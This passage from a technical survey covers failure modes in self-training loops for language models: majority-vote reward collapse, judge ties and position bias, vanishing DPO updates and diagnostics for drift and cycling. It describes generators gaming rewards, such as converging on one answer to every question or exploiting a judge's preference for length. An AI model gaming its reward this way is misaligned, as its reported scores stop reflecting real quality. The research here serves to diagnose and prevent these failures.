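When every candidate fails, the system can add a correct one. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose the better of two descriptions of a person's emotions in a video, and adds the right choice if all four sampled choices are wrong. The wrong choices then get an advantage of −u and the right one gets +u, where u is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right choice. A confident mistake therefore leads to a larger correction. In the full system, this raised the average score from 85.6 to 88.2 on pairs with a planted error, and from 78.9 to 79.8 on ordinary pairs.

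The method needs a known answer, and it suits this task because the answer is a single label. For a mathematics problem, the generator wouldn't learn how to reach the answer from the final number alone. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) instead replaces one failure with a correct response that the generator wrote earlier for the same prompt. That response includes the reasoning, but this only works if the generator has solved the problem before.

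Han and colleagues compare the average reward for a prompt with the average for the whole batch, so an all-wrong group gets a negative advantage and an all-correct group usually gets a positive one. But this comparison gives every response to a prompt the same advantage, good or bad, so they rely on it mainly when the responses already agree.

### Making the reward more detailed

A reward with more levels separates candidates that a pass/fail check would score the same. In *SCOPE-RL*, problems with a pass rate below 50% come with a series of easier sub-questions. Half of the reward depends on how many of these the generator answers correctly before its first mistake. A response earns the other half only if every answer is correct, including the final one. With four sub-questions, a response that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, while one that gets the first wrong earns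 nothing.

A later stage distinguishes between correct solutions. A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or wrong, and the reward favours concise solutions with many useful steps. Solutions with wrong final answers still get zero reward.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,400 problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 55.8% with pass/fail rewards, 65.9% with the sub-questions and 66.4% after both stages. The second stage mainly shortened the responses, from about 6,900 tokens to 5,800. The sub-questions take work to prepare and check. The second stage also brings back a language-model judge whose biases the generator might exploit, although doing so gains no reward for a wrong answer.

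Extra detail in the reward doesn't always help. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding a language model's score for how much the solutions differed from each other lowered the average for both Qwen models.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Some loops have no known answers, so they reward the generator for agreeing with itself. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the generator answers a question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it earns a reward of 1. This works well at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single sample.

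Now suppose that a wrong answer has a 40% share and the correct answer 30%, with the rest scattered. The wrong answer wins the vote, so the update makes it more probable and the correct answer less so. This makes the wrong answer even more likely to win the next vote. With the multiplicative-weights update from the discussion of cycling and a step size of 0.5, the shares change as follows if the wrong answer wins every vote:

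| Updates | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Chance that eight samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.8% | 3% |
| 5 | 89.0% | 5.5% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 92% |

The average reward equals the wrong answer's share, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.99 while accuracy falls from 30% to 0.5%. By then almost every group ties at full reward, so the reward gives the generator no signal to change. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward the probability of the initially most common answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority was wrong much more often.

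### Training runs that collapsed

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 responses per problem. On two of the sets, its best accuracy on new problems was about the same as that of a generator trained with the true answers. On the third, which had about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a run with true answers kept improving. When accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence jumped. The generator had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

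*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar collapses on two datasets. In one example the reasoning was correct, but the generator still gave "0" as its final answer to match the consensus. The accuracy of the majority labels fell almost to zero. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority rewards eventually failed for every combination of model and subject except one, which used a model specialised in mathematics.

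He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that performance rose and then fell with several rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and less on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

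### Why every question can get the same answer

The example above explains why a generator settles on one answer to each question, but not why it gives the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues observe that giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, and Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how training produces this behaviour. All the questions share the generator's parameters, so a slight shift towards "0" affects many of them. The vote then reinforces the shift on each question, and each of those updates also makes "0" more likely on the others.

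In Ding's simulations, the collapse happened only above a certain number of questions, which fits He and colleagues' finding that small datasets are safer. Doubling the strength of the connection between questions cut this threshold to roughly a quarter. In a small language model, removing the direction the questions shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

But shared parameters can also protect a generator from wrong labels. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority labels with those from true labels on the same responses. In a typical batch, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the answer to that question. On 76 questions with a wrong majority, the update from the whole batch still favoured the correct answer in 82% of cases. Unrelated errors largely cancel out, so reversing 30% of the labels at random left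 the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a common rule did not.

The two results are compatible because scattered wrong majorities do little damage, while errors that push towards the same answer build up. Wilson and colleagues examined updates at particular points in training, and their run with true labels still ended ahead, so their evidence explains the early gains better than it predicts the outcome of a long run.

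### How much exploration prevents collapse

A loop can counteract the vote with exploration, meaning any term in training that keeps the answers varied. In November 2026, Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong it has to be. In their simplest model, the generator chooses among n answers to one question. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. If the leading answer has share M and the others are equally common, the two forces balance when

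c = n/(n − 1) × M × (1 − M)

A smaller c lets the lead grow, and a larger one shrinks it. With ten answers and groups of 16, sampling lowers the balance point by an eighth, which gives:

| Share of the leading answer | Exploration that balances the reward |
|---|---|
| 10% (all equal) | 0.088 |
| 15% | 0.124 |
| 25% | 0.182 |
| 50% | 0.243 |
| 75% | 0.182 |
| 95% | 0.046 |

A fresh generator whose leading answer has a 15% share therefore needs exploration just above 0.124 to stay varied. A collapsed generator needs more than 0.243 to become varied again, because its leading answer must fall back through 50%, where the reward for agreement pushes hardest. Weaker exploration reduces the leading answer's share only partway. At 0.18, for example, the share falls from 95% to about 75% and stays there, while a fresh generator with the same exploration would remain varied. When exploration is between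 0.088 and 0.243, the outcome depends on where the generator starts.

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read the exact probability of every answer. They prepared one version of the model that spread its probability almost evenly across the options and another that gave an average of 99.8% to one letter.

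When they slowly increased exploration for the collapsed version, it recovered at the predicted 0.243 in three runs and at 0.240 in the fourth. When they slowly reduced exploration for the varied version, it collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119, somewhat above the predicted 0.088. Under constant exploration, the collapsed version often recovered sooner than predicted, perhaps because the questions shared parameters, whereas the model treats each question separately. In nine of ten collapses from the varied version under constant exploration, all 64 questions ended with the same favourite letter, which supports Ding's account.

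The thresholds depend on the reward, so a setting that works for one reward may fail for another. For TTRL's majority vote, the thresholds are 0.363 and 0.766.

### Where GRPO adds the exploration

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also weaken exploration. Suppose seven of eight samples agree and the loop adds a bonus for rare answers equal to c × −log(share of the group). The seven get a reward of 1 for agreeing and the eighth gets 0, but the eighth's bonus is c × log 7 larger. The eighth has the higher total if c exceeds 1/log 7, or 0.514. If the loop adds the bonus after the division, the reward gap has already grown from 1 to 3.02, so c must exceed 1.55. A KL penalty outside the division also becomes relatively weaker as the samples agree more.

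Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on 128 mathematics problems with free-form answers, using groups of eight. They chose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess had collapsed after 200 steps. When they applied the bonus before the division, with c = 0.6, at most 2% collapsed. Applying the same bonus after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed.

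Preventing collapse kept correct answers among the samples but barely raised the chance that any one sample was correct. With the bonus before the division, 71% of problems had at least one correct answer among 32 samples, compared with 56% without it. A single sample was correct 36.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% before training and 48.1% after training without the bonus. When a reward model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The generator before this training reached 60.3%, so a system with a good selector would have done better on these problems without the training.

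Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike can't change their order. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the majority answer.

### Bringing in outside information

Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the vote. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small labelled set and stopping training when it peaks. This keeps the early gains but doesn't correct the remaining wrong majorities. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains true answers for selected training questions, and its best selection method greatly reduced the collapse. However, that experiment selected from questions already known to have wrong majorities, and a real loop would first have to find them.

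*Co-rewarding* takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the generator, and the accuracy of these labels rose steadily during training. The copy still learns from the generator, so it delays shared errors more than it corrects them. *Tool Verification* gives answers that pass an outside check more weight in the vote. He et al. report early evidence that rewards based on verification can sustain improvement without the usual collapse, at least on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

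## Ties when a judge can no longer tell candidates apart

A pass/fail check has only two results, so ties are hard to avoid. A language-model judge can give finer verdicts, but over many rounds it too can end up rating all the candidates alike. The candidates may have become nearly the same. They may still differ in quality, but the judge's scale may be too coarse to record the difference, or they may all have the top score already. Or the judge may pick whichever candidate it reads first, so its two verdicts cancel when it sees the pair in both orders.

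Some ties are correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests judges on pairs that give the same answer with different citation-like decoration, which should tie. It also uses pairs in which both answers are correct but one has more complete reasoning. A tie on those pairs means the judge can no longer detect the difference. If the candidates have the same content, a better judge won't help, and the loop needs more varied candidates.

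### Candidates that become alike

Preference training tends to make a generator's outputs more alike. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the objective. If two summaries share the highest score, a generator that always writes the first scores as well as one that alternates between them. A KL penalty keeps summaries with equal scores in their original proportions, but if its strength β is 0.1, a lead of only 0.2 points still multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring summary over the other by 7.4.

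When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent random people, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. DPO reduced the variety further. The reduction was larger when the training pairs came from the current generator, because a less varied generator produces less varied pairs for the next update.

Their remedy makes use of ties by choosing the rarest of the high-scoring candidates and rejecting the most common of the low-scoring ones. Every valid description of a person earned the same reward, so rarity alone decided the winner in most pairs. The variety of names, cities and occupations rose by up to 45.6% compared with DPO on current outputs. The method teaches the generator to vary its outputs rather than improve them, but varied candidates give a judge more to choose between.

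### A scale that runs out

Self-rewarding training often uses a five-point rubric in which the judge adds one point each for relevance, covering much of the request, answering its basic elements, being clear and well organised, and being expertly tailored to the user. Suppose draft A of the Reddit summary mentions the date, the beach and the request for tips, while draft E also explains that this is the man's first ever date and that the weather rules out swimming. Most readers would prefer E, but a judge could reasonably give both drafts all five points. If it does, the scores tie and the loop has no pair to train on.

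Ties of this kind become more common as the generator improves. Suppose the quality of its outputs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the judge rounds to a whole number but can't go above 5:

| Average quality | Pairs that tie |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 6 | 97% |

The outputs vary by the same amount in every row. The ties in the first two rows come almost entirely from rounding, and the increase in later rows comes from the limit at 5.

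*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives an early account of this problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt, scored them out of 5, and acted as a "meta-judge" by comparing pairs of its own judgments. It was then trained on the results with DPO to improve both its answers and its judging. The paper reports that answers often differed so little that they tied, and that the researchers had to average 11 judgments per answer to separate them. As training continued, the answers approached the maximum score and further improvement became hard to detect.

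The judge had also become more generous. Its average score for the original model's answers to a fixed set of prompts rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The likely cause is that the judge was trained on the preferences of the meta-judge, which favored the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge also started giving scores such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole numbers, and this restored some of the lost detail.

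The paper doesn't report how often the judge tied, but it gives the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on about 170 pairs in two ways, once counting each tie as half an agreement and once leaving ties out. Together, these figures imply that the judge tied 17% of the pairs before the first round, 10% after it and 23% after the second, even with 11 judgments averaged. In a comparison run that never trained the judge, the share was 5% after four rounds. GPT-4 had a consistent preference in every one of these pairs, so by its standard the judge was missing a difference between the candidates whenever it tied.

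Saturation weakened the signal but did not remove it, and the loop still improved its answers. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.5% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% in the run without judge training.

More recent judges run into the same limit. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) found that a judge's scores no longer ranked newer summarization models. On three public benchmarks, the score for avoiding hallucinations was at least 9.972 out of 10 in every case. The limit depends on the judge as well as the outputs. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges scored most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges spread the same solutions across the scale.

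### Opposite verdicts that cancel

A well-designed loop shows the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tried this on 1,120 pairs of answers. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% with Llama-3-8B.

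These ties become more common as candidates get closer in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked judges which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and between about 24% and more than 45% of the pairs ended in a tie because the verdict flipped when the passages swapped places. When a judge gave the same verdict both times, it was right at least 85% of the time, so judges seldom preferred the worse passage consistently. When they failed to pick the better passage, it was mostly because they didn't notice the difference and chose by position.

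The size of this bias varies widely, even among recent models. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. In 794 of them it picked the summary shown second both times, and in one it picked the summary shown first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and no strong preference for either position.

Two opposite verdicts can still contain a preference if the judge also says how strong each one is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores a verdict +2 if the first candidate is much better, +1 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if the second is better. With q for the preference for candidate A and b for the preference for the first position:

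A shown first: verdict = q + b

A shown second: verdict = −q + b

Suppose the judge finds the first summary much better when A comes first (+2) and slightly better when B comes first (+1). Each summary wins once, so counting wins gives a tie. But the judge has a weak preference for A (q = 0.5, half the difference between the verdicts) and a strong preference for the first position (b = 1.5, half their sum). If both verdicts had been +1, q would be zero and the tie would reflect no preference between A and B.

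Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the candidates before picking a winner uses this remaining preference. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues compared this with picking a winner for each order and then combining the verdicts. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferences.

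### Why the DPO update vanishes

As two outputs become more alike, a model learns less from training on them, and a tie is the extreme case. Even when a judge still picks a winner, the outputs may be so similar that training on them teaches the model almost nothing. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this happens in self-rewarding training with DPO.

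For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β × (1 − σ(d)) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here π is the generator's probability for an output, and ∇log π is the direction to move its parameters to make that output more probable. The number d is the difference between the scores DPO's formula implies for the two outputs, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The gradient is therefore a weight, 1 − σ(d), times the difference between the two outputs' directions.

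The weight can't compensate for similar outputs because it never exceeds 1. It starts each round at 0.5 for every pair, since the generator then equals its reference and d is zero.

The difference between the directions does depend on the outputs. In the simplest kind of generator, an output's probability is proportional to exp(θ · h), where θ stands for the parameters and h is a list of numbers representing the output. The direction ∇log π is then h minus the average h over all outputs. The average is the same for both members of the pair, so it cancels and leaves

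h(chosen) − h(rejected)

If h is (1.0, 0.8) for the chosen summary and (0.2, 0.1) for the rejected one, the difference is (0.8, 0.7). If the rejected summary improves and its h becomes (0.95, 0.78), the difference shrinks to (0.05, 0.02). Making the rejected summary less probable then undoes almost all of the parameter change from making the chosen one more probable.

For neural networks, Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two directions is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. The constant depends on the pair, and the proof assumes text can change continuously, so the theorem explains the tendency but doesn't predict its size.

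They followed Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds of self-rewarding training to see whether the outputs converge. The representations of chosen and rejected answers became steadily more similar, and the average gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank ninefold. GPT-4o-mini stayed the same throughout, so a changing judge can't explain the smaller gap. But it used the same five-point rubric as the loop, so some of the shrinkage could come from scores reaching the maximum of 5 rather than from the answers becoming more alike.

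The generator kept improving, although Wang and colleagues call the result a collapse. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after rounds one to four. The later gains were smaller than the first.

### Taking the rejected output from an older model

Their remedy widens the gap from both ends. Each round works as follows:

1. The current generator and the initial one each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current generator scores all 14.
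2. The current generator's best answer becomes the chosen one. The initial generator's worst answer becomes the rejected one, unless the current generator wrote something that scored as low or lower.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" generator, which writes seven more answers. If its best answer outscores the chosen one, it takes that place.
4. DPO on the improved pairs then trains the current generator, and the loop discards the temporary one.

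Each round needs two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four of the ordinary one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 model, the results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| Ordinary, four rounds | 19.69% | 19.92% |
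| Old rejected answers only, four rounds | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Full method, two rounds | 29.44% | 27.94% |
| Ordinary, outside judge, four rounds | 28.94% | 19.59% |
| Full method, outside judge, two rounds | 35.40% | 19.87% |

The old rejected answers account for most of the improvement. The full method did much better than ordinary self-rewarding with Qwen2.5-7B (35.9% against 18.1%), but only slightly better with Llama-3.1-70B (33.7% against 32.9%).

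In the last two rows, where a separate 13-billion-parameter model was the judge, the full method's advantage almost disappeared after adjustment for length. The method's score reached 26.6% after the first round and then fell. The judge probably favoured long answers, and the larger gap between chosen and rejected answers let the generator learn that preference faster. A stronger training signal also reinforces the judge's errors, including errors that the judge and generator share when one model does both jobs.

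### What weak outputs still teach late in training

After many rounds, the initial model's worst answer will be far worse than anything the current generator writes. The two directions in the gradient then differ a lot, but the weight soon shrinks. It starts each round at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 at d = 2 and 0.007 at d = 5. An easy pair reaches a high d quickly and then has almost no effect.

Such a pair also teaches the wrong distinction at a late stage. Suppose the initial summariser often left out the request for tips and the current one never does. A pair that contrasts their summaries rewards the generator for including the request, which it already does. By then the generator needs to learn which of two complete summaries is better, and the pair doesn't show that.

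The update still changes the generator. In the simple model above, it moves the parameters along the line from the old outputs to the new ones, so it continues every change that training has made, good or bad. For example, answers got longer, averaging 1,324 characters before training, 1,882 after four ordinary rounds and 2,063 after two rounds of the full method.

With old rejected answers alone, the win rate rose by 8.1 points in the second round, 7.5 in the third and 1.9 in the fourth. This pattern is consistent with the old answers becoming less useful for training, though four rounds of a single run can't establish it. Rejected answers from a model a few rounds behind the generator might stay useful longer, but the experiments took them only from the initial model.

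### Test cases that grow easier

A loop can also lose its signal when its candidates move away from the cases that are hard to judge. *PENUMBRA* (Rhodes, October 2026) reports this in a loop that writes test cases for AI agents in regulated professions. The generator tried to write financial advice that broke a rule, such as a ban on leaving out material information, without being detected. Two language models judged every case, and Rhodes treated disagreement between them as a sign that the case was close to the boundary of the rule.

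Across eleven rules, the rate of disagreement in the five successive rounds was 13.3%, 8.1%, 5.2%, 3.8% and 10.0%. The generator's objectives rewarded evasion and novelty, but neither reward led it towards the boundary. Under the first round's criteria, the share of violations that the evaluators caught rose from 86.7% to 93.1%, so the cases had become easier.

Disagreement between the judges fell unevenly, and the counts are small. Out of at most 88 cases in a round, the judges disagreed on about 12 in the first round, three in the fourth and nine in the fifth. Disagreement trended downward over the five rounds for all eleven rules, which is better evidence of a fall, but the rules weren't fully independent because they shared one generator and one pair of judges.

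A single judge's stated confidence didn't reveal which cases were hard. Rhodes prepared compliant answers at three levels of difficulty, and one judge's average confidence barely changed across them, at 0.935, 0.929 and 0.928. On the same answers, disagreement between two judges rose from zero to 3.2% and then 9.1%.

Rhodes's replacement for the loop edits a clear case, a few words at first, until the judges' combined verdict changes. This produced 144 pairs of answers on either side of such a change, with a median difference of 14 words. The pairs are informative about the rule but hard to use with DPO. Rhodes notes that their representations are nearly identical, which makes the gradient vanish. A separate model also disputed 41% of the supposedly compliant answers in the pairs with opposite verdicts, and Rhodes recommends using the pairs only for testing.

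### Forcing a choice

Some loops require a winner from every comparison, so when the judge can't tell the candidates apart, its choices may be random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated how this affects a reward model. Suppose A is one point better than B, and a judge who may declare a tie picks A 47.5% of the time, B 10.9% and a tie 41.5%. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 68.3% of the wins, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.77 points in a Bradley–Terry model.

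This shrinkage doesn't change the order of the candidates, so it mainly weakens the signal and adds noise. Liu and colleagues derive a correction for it. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction won 54% to 56% of its comparisons with one trained by ordinary DPO, excluding ties.

Biased choices between tied candidates are worse than random ones. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good summaries 65% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model will score the longer one 0.62 points higher, and further training will lengthen the summaries. A preference for the first position does less harm if the loop randomises the order, because the choice between tied summaries is then random. But if the newer summary always comes first, the loop will record every tie as an improvement.

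The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had to pick a winner even when two judgments gave the same score. In those cases, its bias towards the judgment shown first rose from 48% in the first round to 88% in the second. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and reweighted the wins, but reported that the bias persisted and limited further improvement of the judge.

### Models that give ties a probability

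Instead of forcing a choice or discarding the pair, a loop can treat "tie" as a third outcome. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model do this. With d for the difference between the scores of A and B, the model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 is:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(−d))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

Its rationale is that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold, here log ν, and declares a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, is:

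P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × exp(−d/2) × P(A wins)

Davidson wanted the odds between A and B in decided comparisons to stay at exp(d), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In both models ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 3 in the first and ν = 1 in the second, equal candidates tie half the time:

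| Difference d | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

Chen, Yang and colleagues built both models into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). For a pair with a winner, training increases d as usual. For a tied pair, it pulls d towards zero, which keeps the relative probability of the two outputs close to what it is under the reference model. The generator can therefore learn from ties which differences to leave alone.

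They tested this on two translation tasks and on the Reddit summaries. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence. The versions with the highest and lowest scores on an automatic quality measure formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the summaries, the tied pairs were those that an earlier DPO model could barely separate.

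Ordinary DPO gave worse results when it was also trained on the tied pairs, with the slightly better output labeled the winner. The two new versions used the same pairs without this loss. They performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and had a smaller KL divergence from the reference model, which is useful in a loop at risk of drift. A developer who cares only about the best score can discard ties, which works equally well and is simpler.

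The ordinary DPO model, trained on clear pairs alone, also usually implied a preference close to 0% or 100% on new tied pairs. Under the weakest restraint tested, switching to Rao and Kupper's model reduced the spread of implied score differences on those pairs from 13.2 to 1.3. A generator that learns only from clear wins can therefore develop strong preferences between candidates of almost equal measured quality.

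Neither set of experiments used ties labeled by people. Liu and colleagues had two language models look for ties in more than 160,000 pairs of an assistant's answers; one found only 847 and the other only 3,553. The advantage of their tie-aware version of DPO grew with the share of tied pairs in the training data, so this version should help most in a loop whose candidates have already converged.

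### Finer scales and the distribution of scores

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time, and its scores were so coarse that 67% of pairs tied. A finer scale doesn't always reduce ties. Changing the range can also shift the scores themselves, although *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that larger judges were generally less affected.

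Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, works better. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives draft E a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives draft A a 55% chance of a 5, a 35% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The usual method gives both drafts a 5, but the weighted averages are 4.90 for E and 4.45 for A, so E wins.

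Wang and colleagues found that the average of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied 20% of the time. Averages rounded to the nearest point tied 16% of the time on the nine-point scale and 3% on the 99-point scale.

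Written reasoning can undo the advantage of averaging over a judge's possible scores. After reasoning in writing, a judge usually gives one score nearly all the probability, so the average barely differs from the most likely score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was right 79.3% of the time without written reasoning and 72.7% with it. Sampling several judgments and averaging them, as *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did, restores some of the variation but takes more compute.

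The average can't separate two drafts if the judge is certain that both deserve a 5. Direct comparison may still work, because the judge doesn't have to place each draft on a scale. When Landesberg tested a judge on picking the better of two answers, scoring them separately captured 21.1% of the possible gain over random choice, and comparing them directly captured 61.2%.

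## Telling the failures apart and seeing how one leads to another

You often can't tell from a loop's own log which failure is happening. Suppose the newest summariser wins 50% of its comparisons with the previous version. The loop may have converged, with no better summaries left to find. The judge may be unable to tell the two versions apart, so it declares ties or guesses. Or the new version may be worse in a way the judge misses, such as getting dates wrong, so the output drifts while the win rate stays level.

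A steady 70% is just as ambiguous. It fits real progress, drift towards something the judge overrates, and a cycle through terse notes, narratives and dense paragraphs. Comparisons with older versions separate the cycle from the other two:

| Opponent | Newest version wins, steady improvement | Newest version wins, three-style cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One version back | 70% | 70% |
| Two versions back | 84% | 30% |
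| Three versions back | 93% | 50% |
| Four versions back | 97% | 70% |

The middle column assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Testing against a single old opponent isn't enough, because the cycling generator also beats its own version from four rounds ago 70% of the time.

### Four tests for a running loop

Comparison with older versions can't distinguish progress from drift, since the judge that overrates the newest version makes all the comparisons. Other tests can:

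| Test | Progress, then convergence | Drift | Cycling | Tie collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version against all earlier ones, using the loop's judge | Wins more against older versions | Wins more against older versions | Loses to some older versions | Mostly ties with recent versions |
| Score from a judge kept out of the loop | Rises, then levels off | Falls, or stops rising early | Rises and falls, or stays level | Stays roughly level |
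| Win rate against a fixed set of outputs, using the loop's judge | Rises, then levels off | Rises or stays level | Rises and falls | Stays roughly level |
| Pairs with a known difference in quality, given to the loop's judge | Picks the better one | Picks the worse one if it has a feature the judge overrates | Picks the better one | Ties, or changes its choice with the order |

The outside judge supplies a gold score, so it needs different weaknesses from the judge in the loop. As the invented refusal policies showed, a strong language model may share the loop judge's weaknesses, so people should do some of the checks.

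The fixed set can hide a cycle. If it contains equal numbers of terse notes, dense paragraphs and narratives, every style wins half its comparisons against the set as a whole. An engineer should therefore record the win rate against each kind of output separately.

For the last test, an engineer can damage good summaries, for example by removing the request for tips or changing a date. The damage should range from obvious to slight, because a judge that notices a missing paragraph may still miss a wrong date. A judge that fails this test is too coarse. If the judge passes but still ties on the loop's own candidates, the candidates have probably become too alike.

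Small samples can make all these readings misleading. With 200 comparisons, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about seven points either way. In the earlier example of gradual cycling, each version beat the last by less than four points. Detecting a three-point lead takes about 1,100 comparisons.

### Cycling and disengagement in competitive coevolution

Researchers in evolutionary computing ran into these problems decades ago. In competitive coevolution, two populations of programs evolve against each other, and each program's score depends on how many opponents it beats. In 1990, Hillis evolved procedures for sorting lists alongside lists that were hard to sort, so that the tests became harder as the procedures improved.

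Because the opponents keep changing, a program's score is a poor measure of its absolute quality. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, separated a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure, much like the proxy and gold scores. They used simple number games to show how a population can "chase its own tail", returning to the same strategies even though each step looks like an improvement.

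One of these games also demonstrates **disengagement**, in which one side wins every contest, so all players on a side score the same and selection can't favor the better ones. In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) gave each player in two populations of 25 a string of 100 bits, all starting at zero. The player with more ones won each contest. Each player faced a random sample of five opponents, and players with more wins were more likely to reproduce. Random mutations changed some of the copied bits.

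When mutations were equally likely to produce a one or a zero, both populations reached 100 ones, although mutation alone would have left them near 50. The researchers then favoured one population by making 75% of its mutations produce ones, compared with 25% for the other. Both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150. By then every player in the favoured population beat every player in the other, so all the winners had the same score, as did all the losers, and selection stopped. Mutation then took the favoured population to about 75 ones and the other back to about 25.

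Such imbalances are common in practice. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being recommender*, systems, note that it is much easier to be an unsorted list than a program that can sort one. One remedy, which Cartlidge and Bullock call reduced virulence, stops rewarding the stronger side for winning everything. If x is the share of opponents a player beats, its score becomes

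f = 2x/v − x²/v²

With v = 1, a player with more wins always scores higher. With v = 0.5, a player that beats half its opponents gets the maximum score of 1, and one that beats them all gets 0. In a loop where one model writes problems for another, v = 0.5 would favour problems that half the attempts solve, which are also the least likely to produce tied groups.

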